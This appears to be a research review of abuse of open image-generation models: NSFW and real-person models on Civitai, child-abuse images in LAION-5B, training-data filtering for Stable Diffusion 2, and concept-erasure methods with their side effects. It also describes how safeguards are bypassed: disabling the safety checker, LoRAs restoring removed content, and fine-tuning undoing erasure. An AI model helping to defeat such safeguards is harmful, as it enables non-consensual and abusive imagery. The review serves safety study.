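*Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) covers the public records of all 87,042 models and 2.7 million pictures on the site up to 15 December 2023. Civitai labelled 8.75% of the models as NSFW and 15.53% as depicting real people.

The team also grouped models and pictures by their tags, which gave much higher figures. By that measure, 72% of the pictures were related to NSFW content and 33% were deepfakes. These figures are too loose to rely on because the NSFW group includes tags such as "sexy attire", and the deepfake group for pictures includes "realistic", which fits any photographic image.

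The study found that 88% of the pictures labelled NSFW came from models without that label. Some of those models may have been mislabelled. But 42% of these pictures had explicit prompts, so ordinary models often drew nudity because the user asked for it. Many people could get explicit pictures without an uncensored model, as long as the program they used had no filter.

NSFW models averaged 3,843 downloads, against 1,156 for other models. Models of real people averaged 582, against 1,539 for the rest. Each covers a single person, so there are many of them, and few people want any one.

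Wagner and Cetinic repeated the exercise a year later in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), with 231,252 models and over 40 million pictures. The share of pictures that Civitai's system rated NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That share appears to include everything above the site's lowest level, "safe for all ages", so it does not mean that 80% of the pictures were pornographic. Some of the ratings also came from automated classifiers, which are prone to false alarms on pictures of women.

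Wagner and Cetinic also tested the ten most downloaded checkpoints by asking each for a picture of a woman and a picture of a man, with no further description. The women were mostly nude and the men mostly in professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL had a similar but weaker bias. The test used the same starting noise each time, so it is only an illustration, but it suggests that the popular checkpoints had become more likely to produce unrequested nudity, which is where a default filter helps most.

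Captioning software may be part of the reason LoRAs learn sexual content. Training a LoRA requires captions, and most people let a program write them. Among the popular models for which Wagner and Cetinic could identify the program, over 70% were trained with captions from one built on the tags of an anime image board. Those tags include many sexual terms and few for nature or art history. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual tag. Someone with no interest in explicit pictures could end up teaching a model sexual terms.

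Hawkins and colleagues focused on models of real people. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRAs. The tag was not limited to famous people, and one of those depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had uploaded only one.

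Hawkins's team also hand-labelled 15,349 reasonably popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face that had Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. About 2,080 of the models depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women. These made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of those based on Flux, which came out in August 2024. The team generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so the figures show what the models' makers intended, not what users did. Hawkins was working at Google DeepMind, which has its own closed image models, but the study uses public records that others can check.

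The most recent count is from Wang and colleagues, whose data run to May 2026. They searched the eight sites with 99 keywords and had GPT-5 sort the results by their descriptions. The sorting was 90% accurate when checked against two human experts on 500 examples. Their total of 23,947 counts each version and copy separately, so it is larger than the number of distinct models. They also call it a lower bound, because the search misses models whose descriptions avoid the keywords.

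| Study | What it covers | Models | Share that are full checkpoints | Models of real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | All of Civitai, December 2023 | 87,042 | 8.0% | 13,516 |
| Wagner and Cetinic | All of Civitai, January 2025 | 231,252 | 4.3% | 33,804 |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, December 2024 | 34,439 | Not given; 80% are LoRAs | 34,439 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight sites, May 2026, only models advertised for restricted uses | 23,947 | 4.8% | 935 |

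Civitai grew 2.7-fold in thirteen months, and almost all of the growth came from add-ons. Models of real people stayed at about 15% of the total. The two counts from around the start of 2025 are more credible because they used different markers and agree closely. Such models may have remained on the site in 2026 despite the low figure for that year, since Civitai had banned them a year earlier and the keyword search could find only openly labeled ones.

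*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched search terms associated with abuse. Those terms include "realistic" and "girl", so the total is weak evidence of how many of the models were abusive.

### Lawful, non-consensual and illegal uses

These counts combine material that differs greatly in legality and harm. Wang and colleagues call a use harmful if at least one site's policy prohibits or restricts it. By that standard, 76% of their models involve sex or nudity and 38% copy characters or other protected work, with some overlap. Much of the sexual material shows invented adults, often in anime style, which is lawful in many countries, though a site may choose not to host it, as Kickstarter chooses not to fund pornography. Most of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai in early 2025 served more ordinary purposes, such as adding finer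 detail, improving hands or imitating Chinese ink painting, but several were plainly pornographic.

With real people, the main question is consent. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of it in any of the model cards they examined. Wei and colleagues point out that not every deepfake is abusive and that a satirical picture of a politician, for example, may be harmless, but politicians appeared in only 841 of the pictures they studied, compared with over 50,000 for actresses. A picture of an invented person can violate consent too, because the training pictures may come from real people. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* describes thousands of pornographic models whose makers trained them on pictures copied from the internet without permission. According to Silberling, Virginia and California were the only American states with rules against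 certain uses of faked pornography when Kickstarter suspended Unstable Diffusion in 2022.

Sexual images of children are illegal in most countries, regardless of how they are made. Wang and colleagues placed 1,105 models in a category for minors in sexual contexts. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic pictures of minors, and they cite a progress report in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material. The two findings are compatible if most of the 1,105 models draw cartoon characters, since the legal status of such images varies between countries. But the 1,105 figure is based on an automatic reading of the models' descriptions, which can't establish what each model draws.

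With its 17 sexual concepts, the safety checker cannot make any of these distinctions.

### What an output filter could still do

The checker would, however, work on pictures from all of these models, because fine-tuning, merging and LoRAs change only the weights and the checker examines only the finished picture. For example, after a 404 Media investigation, OctoML, which generated pictures for Civitai's website, put a filter on every picture it produced for the site, whichever model was used. Nobody had to inspect or relabel the models. A Civitai community manager warned users that it was "a very conservative NSFW filter" that would probably block safe pictures too. That is a fair complaint about the filter's threshold, but not about checking the output.

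A developer can build a safeguard into the weights by leaving sexual pictures out of the training data or by altering the weights to remove a concept. The safeguard then works in every program that runs the model, but a LoRA adds its own changes to the published weights and can restore what the developer left out or removed. Hawkins and colleagues recommend stronger filtering of training data but expect limited results because local fine-tuning is so easy. Wagner and Cetinic also argue that cleaner original data does little about the harms of personalised models, whose makers choose their own pictures and mostly don't disclose them.

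Undoing such a safeguard takes more work than skipping the checker, because someone has to collect pictures and train on them. With add-ons, though, one person does that work and thousands of others download the result.

To measure how much the added training contributes, Wang and colleagues generated pictures with 170 of the restricted models and the 18 general models they were built on. An AI judge scored how harmful each picture was on a scale from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07, while the restricted models averaged 3.42 on prompts in their own area, or 3.49 with their trigger words. Part of this small gap may come from the comparison, because the general models' average covers all the prompts. On all the prompts, the restricted models averaged only 3.12. The general models could already produce much of this material, so a filter on their output would have mattered even without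 any add-ons.

Only 45 of the 1,141 uncensored full checkpoints that Wang and colleagues found came with the safety checker, and the descriptions of eight of those explained how to turn it off. A LoRA file normally contains only changes to the weights, so it has no checker. Wang and colleagues therefore want sites and hosting companies to run the check themselves. They found 3,928 of the models available through Runware, which lets each customer decide whether to enable filtering. If Runware checked every picture before returning it, the same filter would cover all 3,928 models.

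## Filtering the training data instead

After users switched off the safety checker and ignored safety guidance, Stability AI tried to build a safeguard into the weights. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, before releasing that model in November 2022 the company removed adult content from the training images with an NSFW filter from LAION, which supplied the images. A model trained on very few explicit images should generate them poorly in any program that runs it.

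Filtering the training data does not change a finished model, so the developers trained version 2.0 from scratch. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 processor hours, up from 150,000 on the earlier card, but the heading above the figure still refers to version 1, so the figure may not describe the new model.

### The punsafe score

LAION's filter is a small classifier that works on CLIP embeddings from ViT-L/14, the encoder that the safety checker also uses. It gives each image a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means NSFW, according to *CLIP based NSFW Detector*. The model cards call this score punsafe. LAION trained the classifier on examples, while the safety checker compares an embedding with 17 hand-picked phrases. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, says the examples came from searching an older collection for pictures whose embeddings lay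 near keywords for five categories, two harmless ("neutral" and "drawing") and three sexual. *DataComp* (2023), a later project on building image datasets, reports 682,000 training examples and measured the classifier's accuracy at 96.1%.

Users of the classifier choose a threshold and discard every image that scores above it, so a lower threshold is stricter. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a study of hateful content in LAION's data, gives 0.5 as the suggested value. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 used 0.1, which they call conservative. The model card on Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page shows that they raised the threshold for version 2.1. According to *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, they also used the higher threshold for 2.1-base, a smaller variant.

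| Model | Training | Images kept if punsafe is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 512-pixel version | 1.4 million steps from scratch | 0.1 |
| 2.0, 768-pixel version | 290,000 further steps | 0.1 |
| 2.1, 768-pixel version | 55,000 further steps | 0.1 |
| 2.1, 768-pixel version | 155,000 further steps | 0.98 |
| 2.1-base | 220,000 further steps | 0.98 |

A beach photograph with a score of 0.3, for example, would have been excluded from the training of version 2.0 but allowed in the later training of 2.1. At a threshold of 0.98, the filter removes only pictures that score very close to the maximum.

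A strict threshold discards many harmless pictures because they far outnumber explicit ones. The LAION team also trained a different kind of classifier, which caught 96.45% of explicit test images and wrongly discarded 7.96% of harmless ones. Suppose 3% of a million scraped pictures are explicit. At those rates, a filter would miss about 1,100 of the 30,000 explicit pictures. It would also discard about 77,200 of the 970,000 harmless ones, or between two and three for each explicit picture it removes.

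The filtering also doesn't remove pictures at random, because classifiers are most likely to flag photographs of people as explicit. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, LAION's classifier produced far more false positives for women than for men. The developers of version 2.0 therefore probably discarded many more harmless pictures of women than of men, although nobody has published a count.

### What users lost

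Two weeks after the release, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) credited the new dataset with better images of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but conceded that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company said it had loosened the filter in response to their feedback, and that the new filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. It also claimed that version 2.1 was better at anatomy and hands.

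The looser filter applied to only 155,000 of the 1.9 million training steps behind the 768-pixel model, about 8%. Stability AI also attributes the improvement to more data and more training, so the looser filter may not explain all of it. Still, brief further training noticeably changed what the model could draw, and users could do the same with their own pictures.

Other abilities were lost because version 2 encoded prompts with OpenCLIP, an open replacement that LAION had trained, instead of OpenAI's CLIP, which version 1 used. Adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular way to request pictures like those of the well-known game artist, no longer had the expected effect, and celebrities were harder to generate. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* claims that the developers had deleted the names of famous modern artists from the image labels. The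 Decoder reports that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, denied that the developers had deliberately restricted artists' names in prompts or removed their works. He attributed the change to the new encoder, because OpenAI's undisclosed training data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not.

Mostaque's explanation fits how the model works. If the encoder has rarely seen a name, its embedding gives the denoising network little information about the person, even if that person's pictures are in the training data. Fortune (2022) also reported that only the loss of explicit content came from filtering the training data. Many users encountered all the changes on the same day and treated them as one act of censorship. If Stability AI had released the data filter and the encoder separately, the filter's effects would have been much easier to see.

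### Version 2 without the safety checker

The data filter replaced the safety checker. The official download, Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, has folders for the text encoder, the U-Net and the image decoder, but none for a safety checker. It still includes the component that prepares images for the checker.

Some people assumed that filtering the training data made the safety filter unnecessary. In the fast.ai thread *Stable Diffusion v2*, one participant thought the new version could not produce explicit content without further training. Another tested it and found that producing such content was still "trivial". Press accounts overstated the effect of filtering the data. Whiddington, for example, reported on Artnet that it had removed the ability to create explicit images.

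The developers could have filtered the data and kept the checker too. The checker was easy to remove, but Stability AI could have included it at no cost, and it would have caught some of the pictures that the data filter did not prevent. People who wanted nudity would have switched it off, as before, but it would have better protected operators of public services, including the one in the fast.ai thread who had to take the checker from version 1.5 for a Twitter bot.

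### Why Mostaque wanted the explicit images out

Mostaque's stated reason was child protection. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on Discord, adding that developers had to remove one or the other. An image model can combine things that it learned separately, such as a cat and a spacesuit. A model that has learned to depict both children and sex can combine those too, even if no training picture did. When the model runs on a user's own computer, no one else can block such a request.

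Critics accused Stability AI of restricting artistic freedom. A moderator of the Unstable Diffusion community compared the model to a brush, which does not stop an artist from painting anything. Mostaque replied that none of the critics could explain why anyone should publish a model with both kinds of content. He also pointed out that people could add explicit content through fine-tuning, which was much easier than removing it.

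These replies conflict. Version 2 could still depict children, so anyone who fine-tuned it on explicit pictures recreated the combination that Mostaque wanted to prevent. His argument is a good reason for Stability AI not to distribute such a model itself and to make others do some work to build one, but it does not show that such models would stay out of circulation.

The other option, removing images of children from the training data, got less attention. A year later, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online abuse, examined the data and questioned whether AI systems should learn from any photos of children without their families' consent. A model trained without images of children would have been less useful for family pictures and illustration, but it would have reduced the risk. Fine-tuning on adult pornography alone would not have undone that protection,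 because the model would first have had to be fine-tuned on pictures of children.

### Safety guidance on version 2.0

Schramowski and colleagues also ran their I2P benchmark on version 2.0. The table shows the share of images their classifiers flagged as inappropriate, with and without SLD at its strongest setting.

| Type of content | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | Version 1.4 with SLD | Version 2.0 with SLD |
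|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 44% | 9% | 15% |
| Harassment | 34% | 40% | 9% | 14% |
| Violence | 43% | 44% | 14% | 14% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 40% | 7% | 6% |
| Sexual | 35% | 29% | 6% | 5% |
| Shocking | 52% | 51% | 13% | 13% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 37% | 6% | 10% |
| Overall | 39% | 40% | 9% | 10% |

The data filter reduced inappropriate images only in the sexual category, and only from 35% to 29%. It was not designed to reduce violence or hate, since LAION's classifier detects sexual content. *Into the LAIONs Den* similarly found that filtering images with this classifier leaves hateful captions in the data.

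Filtering the data looks much more effective in the test with country names, which measures how often nudity appears when nobody asks for it. The average share of nude images across the 50 countries was 36% for version 1.4 and 12% for version 2.0. Filtering therefore seems to have done much more to protect people who did not want explicit pictures than to hinder those who wrote prompts likely to produce them. The comparison is imperfect because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, and version 1 users had worded the I2P prompts for the old one.

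These figures support Schramowski and colleagues' view that safety guidance on version 1.4 did better than data filtering alone. Their claim that combining the two did best holds only for sexual content (5% against 6%) and the country names (6% against 9%). Overall, safety guidance left 10% on version 2.0 and 9% on version 1.4. Differences of one percentage point are too small to mean much when the classifiers produce so many false positives.

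### Whether to remove the images at all

Rando and colleagues had recommended data filtering in their analysis of the safety checker, two months before version 2.0. They argued that building safety into a system during design is easier than patching it in later, and that careful curation of the training set was therefore "likely much more effective at preventing unsafe uses than any output filter". They did not test this claim.

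Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all inappropriate content from the training data, because safety guidance depends on what the network has learned about such content. They suggested studying balanced datasets instead, which would need a lot of manual work.

Their own results give little support to the worry that filtering makes steering less effective, at least at the level of filtering in version 2.0. At the Medium setting, safety guidance reduced flagged images in the sexual category by 60% on version 1.4 (from 35% to 14%) and by 59% on version 2.0 (from 29% to 12%). At the strongest setting, the reduction was 83% on both. But the filter had not removed all explicit images, and the developers had not filtered the text encoder's training data, so the model could still represent the content that guidance steers away from. A model that could not represent this content might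 respond differently to guidance, though there would also be less to suppress.

Rando and colleagues had the better argument for open models, because users can turn off the safety guidance and keep the knowledge of unsafe content that developers left in the model for the guidance to use. Schramowski and colleagues' advice is better suited to models that a company runs on its own servers.

Stability AI filtered the training data for version 2.0 only after version 1 was already on many people's computers, so anyone who disliked the result could keep using the old model. Rando and colleagues had in mind an earlier intervention.

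### Version 1.5 and the abuse images in LAION-5B

Many people kept using the older models, especially version 1.5, which the company Runway had released in October 2022, a month before version 2.0. Its developers had trained it on the unfiltered data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory still called it "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery".

The observatory had by then found a more serious problem in the training data: child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published on 20 December, searched LAION-5B for it. He used hashes, which are digital fingerprints, to compare images with databases of known abuse material. Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies of a file, while perceptual hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA also match resized or slightly altered copies.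 He also looked for abuse images missing from the databases by searching for images similar to known ones and using classifiers. Outside organisations then verified candidates.

Published counts of child abuse images in LAION-5B vary. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* mentions hundreds of known images, and Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports over 1,000. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, give more than 3,200 suspected images. The counts probably differ because of how far outsiders had confirmed each image. Even the highest is about one in 1.8 million of the dataset's images. Stable Diffusion's developers did not use all of LAION-5B, so none of these counts shows exactly how many of the abuse images any version was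 trained on.

Experts, like Mostaque, had previously thought that image models could produce abuse material only by combining adult pornography with harmless pictures of children. The observatory considered it likely that the abuse images themselves contributed, and pointed out that reusing them harms the victims again, some of whom appear in several pictures. It is hard to tell how much these images contributed, because combining the other two kinds is enough to explain the ability. Removing known abuse images is necessary in any case, but a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children would still be dangerous.

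LAION withdrew its datasets just before the report's publication, citing "an abundance of caution". It said it had used rigorous filters. The observatory acknowledged that LAION had made some effort to remove sexual images of minors, but thought earlier advice from child-safety experts would have helped. 404 Media, citing public chats, reported that LAION's leaders had known such material might be in their data. LAION-5B is a list of links to images, so withdrawing it did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

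In 2024 LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its dataset with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how LAION worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group to compare its links and image hashes with more than 16 million known ones. LAION removed 2,236 links this way without having to open the images. The method can find only material that a child-protection organisation has already identified.

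None of this changed the finished models. So many people had version 1.5 on their own machines that Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said, "We can't take that back." Thiel therefore asked legitimate sites to stop offering such versions for download. Stability AI replied that it had not released version 1.5 and hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion. However, it had provided the computing power to train version 1.5.

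Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools against child sexual abuse, reported in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) that models based on version 1.5 and further trained on adult pornography were still the most popular way to make child sexual abuse images in dark-web communities of offenders. It attributes the particular risk of version 1.5 to its training data, which included abuse images and combined explicit adult images with ordinary pictures of children. Thorn also advised David Evan Harris and David Willner on an essay about the responsibility of sites that hosted the model.

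Runway removed its version 1.5 repository from Hugging Face in late August 2024. It gave no reason, so any connection to the abuse findings or the planned essay is a guess. Other accounts on the site still offered copies. The removal broke programs that downloaded files from Runway's address, such as the Twitter bot that got its safety checker there. In May 2026, thousands of the models that Wang, Xu and Lin counted were still based on versions 1 and 2.

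### Version 3 and current practice

Stability AI continued to filter its training data. In December 2023 it said that its filters kept unsafe content from reaching the models. In 2024 it joined Google, Meta, OpenAI, Civitai and others in committing to Thorn's child-safety principles for AI developers.

Complaints about anatomy returned in June 2024 with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which often drew people with mangled limbs, especially when they were lying down. Many users blamed the removal of nudes from the training data. That is plausible given the problems with version 2.0, but a fault in training could produce similar errors, and Stability AI did not publish a comparison that could show whether the users were right. The company acknowledged that the model had disappointed people and released version 3.5 in October. This is weaker evidence against filtering than the problems with version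 2.0, which Stability AI itself attributed to the filter.

Developers of open datasets now usually combine several filters. A recent example is *MONET* (2026), a collection of captioned images for training image models (unrelated to Wang, Xu and Lin's similarly named study of model-sharing sites). *MONET* first kept only those LAION images that were also in the vetted version of Re-LAION, which removed 1.29 million. It then discarded any image flagged by at least one of three NSFW detectors, two open-source and one in-house, which removed another 1.19 million and left 118.6 million.

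Because each detector misses different pictures, this rule lets fewer explicit images through, but it also combines the detectors' false alarms. Filtering removed only 2.1% of the images in total, though that figure does not show how many were harmless pictures of people, the kind of loss that hurt version 2.0. As a final check, the makers took a few explicit images and inspected the 100 pictures most similar to them. They found nothing harmful, but 100 pictures are a very small sample of 118.6 million, and the makers acknowledge that no filter can guarantee that it catches everything.

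## Changing the weights to remove a concept

Filtering the training data helps only a developer who is about to train a new model. Concept erasure changes a finished model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Two teams published such methods in March 2023, about four months after SLD appeared. They aimed to suppress content by changing the weights, as safety guidance did in the sampling code.

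### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, presented the better-known of the two methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). The team, at Northeastern University and MIT, wanted a safeguard that users could not simply switch off. ESD needs no pictures, only a short text naming the unwanted concept. It fine-tunes the denoising network toward this target:

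$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\bigr)$$

$\theta^*$ is the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ is the copy being trained. The text $c$ names the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The right-hand side is the classifier-free guidance rule with a minus sign, so it points away from the concept. The arrow means training moves the new model's estimate toward that value.

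The target comes from a statement about probabilities:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The new model should produce a picture $x$ less often the higher the probability, under the old model, that the concept $c$ describes it. Suppose two pictures were equally common before, and this probability is 0.8 for one and 0.1 for the other. At $\eta = 1$ the first becomes 8 times rarer than the second, and at $\eta = 3$ it becomes 512 times rarer.

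Each training step has four parts:

1. The program uses the model in training to denoise random noise partway toward a picture of the concept.
2. The frozen original estimates the noise in that unfinished picture twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once without a prompt.
3. The program combines the two estimates into the target.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the new model's own estimate for the concept's name.

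Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps, a tiny amount of computation compared with training a model from scratch.

With the numbers from the SLD example, the original network estimates 0.10 without a prompt and 0.32 for the unwanted concept, so the target at $\eta = 1$ is 0.10 − (0.32 − 0.10) = −0.12. When someone prompts for the concept at the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the original model gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.22 = 1.75. The edited model gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (−0.12 − 0.10) = −1.55, assuming that training has left the estimate without a prompt unchanged.

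SLD can reach the same value only if the program subtracts the safety term. With ESD, the ordinary formula is enough because the network itself returns the negatively guided estimate. The sampling code has no safety term that a programmer could leave out, so any program that loads the edited weights behaves the same way. Users can still change the guidance scale, but for a prompt that names the concept, this only changes how far sampling moves away from the concept.

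The result also depends on which weights are trained. The U-Net's cross-attention layers bring the prompt into the image, while the other layers respond mostly to what is already in the image. Training only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removes a concept mainly when the prompt names it, which suits removing a particular artist's style. Nudity often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues trained the other layers instead to remove it (ESD-u).

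### What ESD removed and what it damaged

On the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from version 2.0 and 134 from the ESD model. Erasing one word from a finished model removed more nudity than retraining on filtered data had in version 2.0. The erasure did not address violence or hate, which I2P also covers.

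Standard measures suggested that this cost nothing. The FID score even improved slightly at $\eta = 1$, from 14.50 to 13.68, and worsened to 17.27 at $\eta = 3$. The match between picture and caption hardly changed. But a direct test with ten kinds of ordinary objects showed damage that grew with the strength of the erasure:

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
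|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from the weakest setting to the strongest removed another 9% of the nudity and made the damage about five times as large. Erasing whole classes of objects did more harm. The team made ten models, each with one object erased, and checked their pictures with an image classifier. The classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of the pictures, down from 78.2%. For the nine objects each model was meant to keep, recognition fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. One model erased "French horn" almost completely, but recognition of the other objects fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" barely worked, because the model removed the crosses but still drew the buildings.

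Gandikota and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their method, ESD, "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but on the project's website they claim only that it is "not easy to circumvent". Later research supports at most the weaker claim, since erased content could often be recovered. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), ESD cut the share of pictures showing the target concept from 96.1% to 26.5% with ordinary prompts, but the share was 66.7% when testers tried to bring the concept back.

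### Methods after ESD

*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes ESD's training target as a central building block of the many erasure methods that rely on fine-tuning. *Obliviate* (2026) applies negative guidance in training, as ESD does, but to autoregressive image generators, which build a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it. It found the same trade-off. Stronger guidance generally erased more, but it sharply worsened the FID score on one of the models.

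Unified Concept Editing (UCE) avoids step-by-step training. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, write its objective as a sum of three penalties on the matrices $W$ that pass the prompt to the U-Net:

$$\min_W\; \|W t_f - W^* t_\emptyset\|^2 + \lambda_1\,\|W t_r - W^* t_r\|^2 + \lambda_2\,\|W - W^*\|^2$$

The vector $t_f$ encodes a text to forget, $t_r$ a text to retain, and $t_\emptyset$ an empty prompt, while $W^*$ is the original matrix. The first penalty makes the unwanted text act like an empty prompt, the second protects other texts, and the third keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The best $W$ has an exact formula, so it can be calculated directly. RECE, a successor, repeats the procedure for any text representations that still lead to the unwanted content.

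*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) takes a third approach, using pairs of generated images that differ only in the unsafe element, such as the same person in the same forest with and without clothes. Training moves the model toward the safe image and away from the unsafe one. The pairing matters because an unsafe image alone doesn't show whether the model should forget the nudity, the person or the forest. Violence was harder to remove than nudity because it takes so many forms, so the researchers had to split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, train a separate LoRA add-on against each, and merge the four.

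### What the usual quality scores miss

Many erasure papers since ESD have reported strong safety with almost no loss of quality. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual scores, FID and CLIP, are too coarse to detect the loss. Neither reliably detects a vase in the wrong colour or the wrong number of dogs.

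The team therefore used TIFA, a benchmark with about 4,000 prompts and over 25,000 questions about objects, colours, counts and positions. A separate AI model answers the questions about each picture, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The table shows results for several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first column of numbers is the share of I2P's sexual prompts for which a detector found nudity.

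| Method | Prompts with nudity | TIFA (higher is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 34.3% | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| SLD | 20.8% | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.85 |
| RECE | 6.0% | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 |
| MACE, which can erase dozens of concepts | 6.3% | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.87 |
| AdvUnlearn, which trains against attempts at recovery | 1.1% | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 |
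| DES, which edits the text encoder | 1.2% | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| SAGE, the team's own method | 1.2% | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 |

DES is the clearest case of the problem. Its FID score is better than the original model's, but its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower, and its score on food questions drops from 84.1 to 71.1.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text encoder, which several of these methods retrain without changing the U-Net. Retraining pulls the embeddings of many different prompts closer together, so that "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" become harder to tell apart. The team measured this by dividing the embeddings' average squared distance from their mean by the same figure for the original encoder. The ratio was 0.80 for DES and 0.72 for AdvUnlearn, which also lost more on TIFA. Within DES, the ratio was lowest for food, at 0.68.

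SAGE adds two further training penalties to DES. One applies when the embeddings are less spread out than in the original encoder, and the other preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. On GenEval, a second benchmark of objects, colours and counts, SAGE scored 59.8, against 60.8 for the original model and 56.7 for DES. SAGE's quality results therefore extend beyond the benchmark that inspired the method. Its safety results are narrower because all 6,911 pairs of training prompts came from the sexual category.

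Erasing a concept can damage neighbouring concepts much more than these averages suggest. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on 5,056 prompts built from 79 everyday objects with different sizes, colours and materials, using image classifiers to check four pictures per prompt. With ESD, the share of pictures showing an object that should have been erased fell from 92.7% to 32.8%, but the share showing an object that should have been kept also fell, from 92.2% to 53.9%. UCE preserved the most of the six methods, at 66.9%. Objects similar to the erased one were affected most. For example, erasing "red car" affected red buses.

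Erasure also attached attributes to the wrong objects. After the team erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. It is unclear how far such results apply to erasing nudity, where the neighbouring concepts are skin, bodies and swimwear. The complaints about anatomy in version 2.0 suggest that users would notice damage to those concepts.

According to *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), an edited model can pass a benchmark that uses one fixed seed and still be unsafe with other seeds. The figures for remaining content, including SAGE's 1.2%, are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for guaranteeing that a model will never draw the removed concept.

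### Erasure that survives further training

Stable Diffusion's users often fine-tune it, so an erasure that lasts only until the model is fine-tuned is of limited use to them. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reported that fine-tuning an edited model on unrelated, harmless pictures could bring an erased concept back. A shop that fine-tunes an edited model on its own product photographs could therefore weaken the safeguard without noticing.

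Alam, Saadi and colleagues tested how common the problem is. For *SPQR* (2025), they applied eleven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained the edited models further on harmless data, and measured harmful output before and after. They expressed the change as a robustness score:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the rise in harmful output. A score of 0.5 means no change, a lower score means the model became more harmful, and a higher score means it became less harmful. The table shows the scores for five of the methods.

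| Method | All weights trained, general pictures | LoRA, general pictures | All weights trained, prompts in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.291 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.740 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.756 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.138 |

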